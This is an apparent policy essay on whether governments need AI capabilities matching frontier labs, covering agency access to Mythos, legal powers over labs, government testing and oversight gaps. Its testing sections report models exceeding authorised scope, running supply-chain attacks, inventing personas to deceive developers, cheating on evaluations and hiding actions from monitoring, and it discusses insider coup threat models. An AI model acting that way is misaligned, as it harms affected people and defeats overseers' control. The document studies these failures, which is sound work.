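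Governments also find it harder to recruit such people. Labs generally pay more and hire faster, while a government security clearance, if one is needed, may take months. Once hired, an engineer may face old computers, scattered data and managers who risk blame if a new tool fails but gain little if it works. A department with few engineers is slow to fix these problems, which makes it harder to attract more engineers.

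More technical staff would help most in the departments where a lab's insiders could do the most damage, such as the central bank, the armed forces and the power grid's regulator. A government might need only a few hundred people who use AI well in such places to withstand an attack, though it would need thousands to match a lab across all its work.

### How federal agencies waited for Mythos

It can take agencies a long time to start using a model even when they want it, as happened with Mythos in 2026. In early April Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 40 companies and other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Axios reported on 21 April that some federal agencies were using it too, but CISA was not. Anthropic had told CISA what the model could do but had not given it access.

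The law did not clearly prevent agencies from using Anthropic's products. A court order in March had blocked the administration's ban on government use of them, according to The Straits Times. In April, the budget office emailed departments about a "modified version" of Mythos and told them to expect more information within weeks. By the end of that month, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios.

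Many agencies were still waiting for clear instructions in June. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026), which drew on interviews with five unnamed people, reported that some agencies' chief information officers did not know how they were supposed to use Mythos to scan their networks, and that others could not get it. One of the five blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, for a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, while private companies were already using the model. In early May, when the White House had given no guidance, Anthropic had briefed the information officers itself.

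These accounts are anonymous, and some come from people with a grievance. The White House office did not respond to a request for comment. Another of the five said that the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases, but that access was "not some magical silver bullet" because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it.

*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June. The agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. Two days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the newer Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, then lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). An information officer deciding that month whether to build anything around Mythos had good reason to hesitate.

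By 7 July CISA was reportedly scanning government code with Mythos (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). A team that already staged test attacks on other agencies was doing the work and had found a "large number" of flaws, according to an unnamed source cited by CPO Magazine. CISA had waited about two months for access and then started using the model within a month, so for this team, at least, permission seems to have been a bigger obstacle than skill.

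Other agencies moved more slowly. The Department of Agriculture was only beginning to try Mythos in late August, and Brannum said it was still asking how to use and protect the model. In September Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said that some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" and recommended starting small and training staff. She may well be right, but a lab could use the same argument to delay giving a government a model it was entitled to. A right of access would need to specify who decides whether an agency is ready.

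On 30 November Anthropic opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to verified public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government, according to its announcement, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). The first companies had received Mythos nearly eight months earlier. A team that started in December had a better model than those companies had begun with, but it had missed eight months of practice. Between April and July alone, some of the organisations with early access confirmed at least 129,000 flaws, by their own unaudited count, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026).

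Some agencies used the wait to prepare. According to one of Washington Technology's sources, information officers were working with companies to install security updates faster, hear about new flaws sooner and automate more of the repairs. This work would help with any model. It also makes an agency that ignored AI for years less likely to rush to connect it to sensitive systems during a crisis, before anyone has learned to supervise it.

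### Borrowing the lab's engineers

If governments lack people who know the models, labs could lend them engineers, as Anthropic reportedly did for the NSA. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says about six engineers were there to support offensive operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up the model.

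Placing engineers with customers is becoming more common in business. OpenAI and Amazon's cloud company now jointly send engineers to work inside customers' computing environments, with the customers' data and systems. A government would need a manageable number of engineers too. Six for each of the 15 US Cabinet departments would be only 90, though a department such as Defense would want far more than six.

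Engineers on loan to an agency can quickly teach its staff how to write instructions, build scaffolds and recognise a model's typical errors. They are less useful for deciding which flaw in a 30-year-old payment system to repair first, since the people who maintain that system know it better. However skilled they are, engineers lent to the benefits agency for a month could still have to wait for its lawyers to let them see the data.

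Borrowing engineers from the lab gives an agency little protection against the lab itself. The lab could recall them in a dispute, and they would learn where the agency's defences are weak. The agency could reduce these risks by having its own staff work alongside them from the first day, keeping all the code the engineers write, and ending the arrangement after a fixed period. It could also hire contractors who do not work for any lab, though they would need time to learn the newest models.

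### Whether better models need less skill

The gap in skill might shrink without any policy if models become easier to use. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could write and run its own code while it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check those predictions against what happened. Earlier models needed engineers to build such tools for them.

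Booz Allen, an American government contractor, told Anthropic's early-access programme that one analyst using Mythos Preview on paid work had reviewed eight working systems, with 138 collections of code, in 12 days. The company estimated that the job would once have taken a larger team several months. Booz Allen sells such services and the figures are its own, so the saving may be smaller than it claims. The analyst was presumably a security specialist, so the case is good evidence that the model helps an expert do more, but weaker evidence that a beginner could do the job.

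When a model finds flaws faster, people have more of them to check. Anthropic expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises technology managers to set aside more staff for it, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Suppose the model reports 1,000 suspected flaws a week and an official needs two hours to confirm and repair each one. Twenty officials working 35 hours a week can handle 350 of them, and running more copies of the model to search for flaws will not raise that number. If a better model does most of the confirming and drafts reliable repairs, so that an official needs only half an hour per flaw, the same twenty can handle all 1,000.

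Whether better models reduce an agency's need for skilled staff depends on how far officials can trust the model to work without close supervision. In August 2026 AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was authorised to do in 9 of 43 cyber experiments, affecting real people and organisations, according to 凤凰网. Better models may need less help to write code, but until they reliably stay within their instructions, an agency that lets them work on live systems will need skilled people who can set limits, notice when a model crosses them and shut it down.

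## What the state has that a lab lacks

A government can have fewer chips, fewer engineers and older checkpoints than a lab and still be more powerful. It holds secrets that would make the lab's model more useful, it can order the lab to stop, and it has police and an army to enforce the order. A tax office with old computers can still collect taxes from a hedge fund with new ones. If the same is true of AI, a government needs a reasonably good model but has little reason to match the lab's.

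### Secrets, test ranges and weapons

Part of a government's advantage comes from what it can give the model to work with. This is the asset gain that Goemans and colleagues describe. Most of their examples are things a private company rarely holds: knowledge of stealth technology and nuclear physics, unpublished data on pathogens, a state's decryption keys, and software flaws an agency has found and kept secret. Their examples also include specialised hardware and cyber ranges that only government staff can use.

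Secret knowledge can substitute for a large amount of compute. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt of finding a way into a foreign army's radio network. A lab that made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of success. An intelligence agency already knows of one flaw in the radios' software and shows it to the model, which raises the chance per attempt to 1 per cent. The agency then needs only 100 attempts to reach the same 63 per cent, using a tenth of the compute.

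If the agency has a test range with the same radios, it can let the model practise there without alerting the foreign army. Weapons laboratories also hold records that nobody else could easily collect, such as measurements from the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out up to 1992.

Nobody has published a measurement of such gains. Goemans and colleagues admit that secrecy makes their size "very hard to estimate", and that a lab that tests a model with one agency learns little about what another agency could do with it. The thousandfold gain from specialised data that they cite comes from published research. That gain shows that the right data can matter a great deal, but not how much classified data would add.

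These assets also suit some purposes much better than others. Stealth technology doesn't help a government find out what a lab's executives are doing with an unreleased model. Knowing of secret flaws in the lab's software might, but investigators would normally need a court's permission to use them against an American company. Such flaws stop being useful once someone fixes them, and the organisations that used Mythos to check their own software in 2026 may have fixed some that intelligence agencies were saving. A benefits office or a legislature has few assets of this kind.

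### Early access by invitation

A government's legal powers are easier to observe, because the Trump administration used several of them on labs in the summer of 2026. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites labs to give the federal government early access to "covered" frontier models, which the government identifies with classified tests of their cyber skill. The NSA runs those tests, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

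The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the lab gives it to other trusted partners. The original plan was 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order would make the country less competitive.

The order directs federal agencies but imposes no duties on labs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet, stresses that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to impose either lawfully.

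The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether a lab that joins can still share models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress calls the framework a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, but outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the text.

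Even if every lab takes part, the order does little to reduce the insiders' lead. The 30-day period comes before a release, so a lab apparently doesn't have to offer a model it intends to keep to itself, such as OpenAI's mathematics model. And because the tests measure cyber skill, they could miss a model that is strong in persuasion or AI research instead.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

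Ten days after the order, the administration showed that it could also compel a lab. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter's ban on access by foreign nationals applied even to the company's own employees.

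An order about foreigners led Anthropic to shut out Americans too, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the rule could also apply to software that sends requests to a model automatically. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request. It had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people and presumably could not check all their nationalities in an evening.

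*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small. But it said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The administration's motives were harder to judge because it was already fighting Anthropic in court.

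The export controls had a stronger legal basis than the executive order. RUSI quotes the government's concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That wording comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model. Transformer argued that Congress had not designed those laws for this purpose.

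The government relented in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models", according to Lutnick's letter, as reported in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). So an order that lasted 18 days gave the government a continuing say in what Anthropic releases. Four weeks after the White House disclaimed any power of pre-clearance, Lutnick announced that officials had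 worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, but the Commerce Department could send another such letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House got a similar result from OpenAI without an order, by asking the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI confirmed this on 26 June, the day the government partly reopened access to Mythos 5. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

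OpenAI complied but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Nobody cited a law that required OpenAI to agree. But the company had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and RUSI says the government can also compel what a lab offers voluntarily. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, so the episode now has little practical effect, but the government could make the same request about the next model.

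### Overruling a lab without matching it

In June the administration took a leading lab's best products off the market within hours, though it had no comparable model and had not itself found the alleged flaw. That is good evidence that a government can overrule a lab on public releases.

The evidence that the state can control what insiders do in private is weaker. The directive covered foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 while parts of the NSA were without it. For those 18 days, the order may have widened the gap between insiders and the state. To enforce an order against internal use, the government would need inspectors who could read the lab's logs.

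Labs also obeyed for commercial reasons. Anthropic wanted to sell Fable again, and OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-5.6 without a dispute. Executives who were trying to seize power would care less about sales.

### Other ways to compel a lab

The American government has several more legal powers over labs, though it has used some of them only as threats.

| Power | Legal basis | Use on frontier labs | Position in autumn 2026 |
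|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Executive order, voluntary for labs | Previews of covered models for up to 30 days | Framework final but unpublished in mid-October |
| Export controls | Statute | Suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| Informal request | None | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI has since released newer models |
| Licensing | No federal statute | None | Bills before Congress |
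| Investigation | Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into several companies | Under way |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act | Pentagon threat to Anthropic in February | No known use on a lab |
| Procurement | Contract and purchasing law | Supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic | In force |

A licensing law would give the government clearer power to stop a lab from releasing a model, or perhaps from using it internally. Several bills in Congress would require safety evaluations before release or provide ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Labs could challenge licensing under the First Amendment if courts treat a model's output as speech.

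Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

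The bill would make it much harder to repeat what happened in June, which suits Anthropic but would also protect labs from a president with a grudge. It is less suited to the danger of a coup, because insiders who used a model to plan a persuasion campaign or find gaps in the constitution would not obviously meet any of its conditions.

A government could use its investigative powers to help find out what insiders at a lab are doing. The FTC is examining several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the FTC protects consumers and competition, so it may never ask who inside a lab can use a model without monitoring.

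The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. A government short of inference compute could use it to get chips that a lab had promised to someone else. It is less clear that the act could force a lab to retrain a model without its safeguards. Congress also has to keep renewing the act's main powers.

Procurement gives the state leverage mainly over a lab that needs federal contracts. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms and was designated a supply-chain risk as a result.

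Officials may not use these powers. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but has no formal means of enforcement. On 4 October he also created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

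### Police, courts and armed force

If a lab ignored a lawful order, a court could freeze its bank accounts and the police could arrest its executives. The lab's data centres cannot move, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. A government can therefore shut one down by cutting off its power, unless the data centre has its own generators, or by sending soldiers to occupy it. None of this requires a frontier model, but if the government's own AI ran in the same data centre, the shutdown would stop that too.

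This is the best reason to think a government doesn't need parity. The argument fails only if insiders can stop the police or soldiers from arriving, or make them unwilling to act. Forethought describes how AI might help insiders do either.

Hacking an army's autonomous weapons is the most direct method, and insiders might not need to capture many. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Weapons operated by people are much harder to hack, so the danger depends partly on how far the state has automated its forces.

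Even with a brilliant design, insiders who built their own weapons in secret would need factories, metal and explosives, and someone to supply them. At present, such a project would be far harder to hide than a computer program.

Persuasion could weaken the state without any fighting. Police act on warrants, which judges sign when somebody presents evidence. If insiders can convince ministers that the lab is harmless, or the public that the investigation is a political vendetta, the police may never get their orders.

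The insiders could also move too fast for the state. Forethought expects advanced AI systems could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If a judge took three days to issue a warrant, each copy of the insiders' model could do three months to three years of planning before the police arrived. Courts could respond by keeping judges on call and agreeing in advance what evidence would justify shutting down a data centre.

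All of these routes depend on future AI, and no lab is known to have tried any of them. For now, a government that knows what a lab is doing can stop it by force. That advantage will shrink if insiders' models improve while the state lets software control more of its weapons and make more of its decisions.

### A government stronger than the lab

The same powers make a government more dangerous once it has the lab's model. A president using a model with superhuman strategic ability also commands federal law enforcement, which a lab's chief executive with the same model still has to worry about. Guaranteed access meant to protect a country from a lab could therefore leave the head of government stronger than the lab or any other branch of the state.

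The early-access order gives the executive branch up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners, but its published parts don't provide the same early access to Congress or the courts. The lab's staff have the model too, so the executive's access is not exclusive. But Davidson worried less about heads of state mainly because they would have to intervene heavily in a lab to get its best models, and the order removes part of that obstacle.

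Governments already use frontier models in the areas where they hold the most power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions reports that Claude was involved in the American raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped select targets in Iran. Government contracts often forbid labs to keep any data, which makes it hard for them to notice abuses. Legislators often lack access to classified work or the expertise to question it.

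Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Several military commanders did so during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. An AI system might not refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In some situations, the robots carry out illegal orders that soldiers would have rejected.

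Ordinary bureaucracy limits leaders too. A president who wanted to investigate every donor to the opposition would need thousands of people to read bank records, and some of them would object or tell a journalist. With enough AI agents, he might need only a few dozen people.

None of this makes a lab the safer holder of the model, since a lab's executives face no elections, while a president at least has to deal with courts, voters and a legislature. The danger comes from giving the executive branch a much better tool without giving one to the institutions that check it.

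### Rules for the executive and access for those who check it

Forethought's proposals would limit what the executive can do with AI and strengthen the bodies that oversee the executive. Forethought wants Congress to put rules on autonomous weapons into law, because they are now governed by a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon could withdraw. The law might cap how many of these weapons one person can command, require several people to authorise their use, or prevent them from operating in certain places. Congress could add such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year.

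AI systems in government could also be required to follow the law as well as their instructions. This is hard because lawyers disagree about what the law allows, and a model would have to judge cases that no court has decided. A narrower rule against helping to overthrow the constitutional order would cover fewer abuses but interfere less with ordinary work.

Other proposals would have agencies keep full logs of how they use AI and treat them as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a court that handles secret surveillance cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers would find it easier to talk to Congress.

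A committee would need AI to make use of those logs. Suppose a department runs 300 agents that each process a million tokens an hour. The committee would need 15,000 people, each reading 20,000 tokens an hour, to keep up. A model could read everything and pass on a few dozen suspicious cases a day. It should come from a different lab than the department's model, because two models from the same lab could share a flaw or a hidden loyalty.

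For this reason Forethought wants legislators and judges to use AI themselves, with training, custom tools and technical experts on their staff. It also suggests that Congress revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on technical questions until 1995. Congress would then be closer to using AI in its own work than to just being briefed on it. A legislature can withhold money and change the law, so it doesn't need to match the executive's AI, but it does need to understand what the executive is doing in time to act.

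These measures depend on people who want to use them. A committee that the president's party controls may ignore the reports it receives, and a leader intent on seizing power could order officials to stop keeping logs. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone and might never try without a clear opportunity. Its proposals could also slow the government's use of AI, and it favours those that add protection with little delay.

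### Governments without a frontier lab

A government can use most of the legal powers described here only against a lab in its jurisdiction. Allied governments could not order Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and their police cannot search a data centre in Texas.

A large market gives a government some leverage over a lab. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. The EU can also restrict sales in Europe, but that would take the model away from European companies while the lab's own staff kept using it. Some countries are therefore trying to build their own models. In Britain, a group of companies that includes the arms manufacturer BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. This would give the British government power over a lab only if the model came close to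 the American ones.

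## What a government learns by using or testing the model

To use its powers against a lab, a government has to know what the lab's models can do and what insiders are doing with them. Guaranteed access would help officials learn what the models can do. They could test a model on set tasks or use it on their own problems, and they would learn different things from each. They would learn little either way about what insiders are doing with the models.

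### Testing and everyday use

A tester gives several models the same tasks under the same conditions, which makes the results easy to compare. The tester can also repeat a task a hundred times, remove the safeguards, and let a model try things that nobody would allow on a live system. An agency that uses a model for its daily work has much less control, but it learns how well the model works with the agency's own files, software and staff.

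Suppose a tax authority tests a model on drafting replies to taxpayers' letters, and the model gets 95 out of 100 sample letters right. After three months of use, the authority finds that the model often gives bad advice to people handling a dead relative's taxes. The test missed this because the sample contained no such letters. The authority also finds that its staff have stopped checking the drafts, which it could not have learned by testing the model alone.

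The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called this kind of discovery "learning by using" in *Inside the Black Box* (1982). His main example was aircraft. Engineers could calculate and test a lot before a new aircraft carried passengers, but they needed years of flying to learn how its parts wore out and how often its engines needed an overhaul. Manufacturers used some of this knowledge to improve the design, and airlines used the rest to cut the cost of running the aircraft they already had, for example by leaving more time between overhauls.

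The tax authority could likewise act on some of its discoveries alone, by having a person answer letters about dead relatives. It would probably need the lab's help to get a model that answered them well. The lab also hears from its other customers, so it may learn more from their use of the model than any one agency learns from its own. Aircraft stay in service for decades, but a lab may replace a model after three months, and some of what an agency knows about the old model's mistakes then goes out of date.

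Everyday use is better than testing at exposing rare faults. If a model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 2,000, a test of 100 tasks has only about a 5 per cent chance of showing it. An agency that gives the model 3,000 tasks a day will run into the mistake on most days, though somebody still has to notice it. Labs have the largest records of everyday use. For Astra's system card, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's programming tasks, enough for a mistake this rare to turn up about 27 times.

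Testers and users also need different kinds of access. In the discussion below *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter recalled that OpenAI once gave GPT-4's base model liberally to outsiders, but that most did not care about it because the finished product was much more useful. A researcher studying how training changes a model would have wanted the base model, while an official answering letters would not. Another commenter noted that the EU's code of practice expects evaluators to get versions with minimal safeguards, which a ministry would rarely want on its staff's computers. A law that promised a government "access" would have to specify both kinds, or a lab could satisfy it by providing only the less useful one.

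Some public bodies already combine using models with testing them. In July 2026, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. In the United States, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of models when the government buys them for its shared AI platform, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

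### What government testers have found

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave it security tasks inside a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra went outside the scope of its task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

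AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own evidence points the other way. In the simulation based on its staff's programming tasks, Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, and OpenAI found it better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be right, because ordinary programming is less likely to prompt misbehaviour than a security test without filters. A government that saw only OpenAI's figures might have trusted Astra with security work that needed much closer supervision. An agency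 using the released version might never have discovered the problem, since the filters would have blocked most such attacks.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its test, because Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently as a result. But AISI has also seen Mythos 5 do something similar to what Astra did, on the real internet. AISI was comparing seven models on two practice ranges over 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. Mythos 5 exceeded its authority during this exercise, and its attempts included an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

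Test scores can mislead in other ways. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest practice network in every run, but the network had no security team to fight back, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) noted. The result may therefore overstate the danger of a real attack, though AISI also thinks better scaffolds and bigger budgets could improve the model's performance.

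The American testers have told the public much less. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June includes only a handful of model evaluations. The recent ones cover DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so Americans learn more from them about a foreign competitor than about the labs that could threaten their own government.

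In June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. One joint assessment still came out on AISI's website in July. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, trailed the leading American models in cyber skill.

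The administration has since renamed the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it had no permanent leader and was still not publishing assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. It still works on methods. In October its partner Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The best of the roughly 30 models Scale AI tested answered about 67 per cent correctly (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). NIST has asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

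The White House may know as much about the models as it did before June, but Congress, the courts and allied governments know less because they can no longer read what the testers find. Former officials also said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings.

### What neither testing nor use can show

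Officials cannot learn from using or testing a model how much compute the lab's insiders are using, for what purpose or on whose orders, or whether the lab already has a newer checkpoint. For example, a lab's staff might run 30,000 agents on the same version of the model that the government has. The government's tests and daily work with the model would look exactly the same whether all 30,000 agents were repairing the lab's products or 600 of them were planning a campaign against the finance ministry for the chief executive.

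Outsiders often know about a lab's decisions on training runs only because the lab chooses to disclose them. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI announced that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones. A government could have used Astra every day that month without learning either fact.

The law does not reliably fill this gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU's rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Congress, as they stood in January 2026, and finds three weaknesses.

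First, it is unclear which internal uses the rules cover. Both state laws mention internal use but do not define important terms such as "extensively". The EU's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it requires the detailed report on a model only when the company places the model on the market. The bill in Congress would let officials request a model's code and weights, but they could enforce its rules only against systems that a company had released.

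Labs also change their internal systems more often than they report on them. The state laws require a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use but don't specify which changes call for an update in between. A lab that started using a new checkpoint internally every two weeks could go through six before its next summary.

The third weakness, and the hardest to fix, is that regulators cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, so they may not know what to ask about. California and New York receive summaries of risks but not the underlying test data, and have no independent way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

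*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that labs write a document on each advanced system's abilities and safeguards before they start using it internally, and share it with relevant government agencies. Labs would also set rules on which employees could use the system and for what. In return, the government might help them with energy and security. Officials would learn about new checkpoints much sooner than they do from a quarterly summary. The document would help less against a chief executive plotting a coup, since he would leave his own project out of it.

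### Australia's Medicare files

A lab may also be slow to discover what its own models have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files in the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the breach later that month, as Help Net Security reported.

Australia therefore waited at least ten weeks to hear from OpenAI. For at least the first month, OpenAI did not know either, so even a strict duty to report could have shortened only the rest of the delay, which lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

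The two American state laws require reports of a serious incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If the breach counted as such an incident, OpenAI might have met California's deadline but would have missed New York's, even if it had learned of the breach on the last day of August. Reports under both laws go to state officials, so meeting either deadline would not have warned Australia.

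Testing OpenAI's models might have warned Australian officials that an agent could do such a thing, but it could not have told them that an agent had done it. The portal's records of who had opened which files were probably their best chance of finding out sooner. A government that wants to know what a lab's agents are doing should therefore watch its own networks closely, whatever access it has to the model.

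### Whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes reveal things that reports would leave out, such as who ordered a secret project. California's law protects some of them if they speak up, but the version of New York's act that Kwon and Casper examined does not.

A dispute at OpenAI in October shows that talking to outsiders can be risky for employees even when a lab says it welcomes outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders cannot tell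 who is right without seeing what the employees shared.

Whistleblowers will also become less useful as AI agents replace the engineers who might have talked.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a lab with roughly the same access as its employees. OpenAI had already tried a limited version between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

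The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and their computers never left the building. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

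The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

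In October Anthropic made a stronger arrangement with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may request removals only for certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

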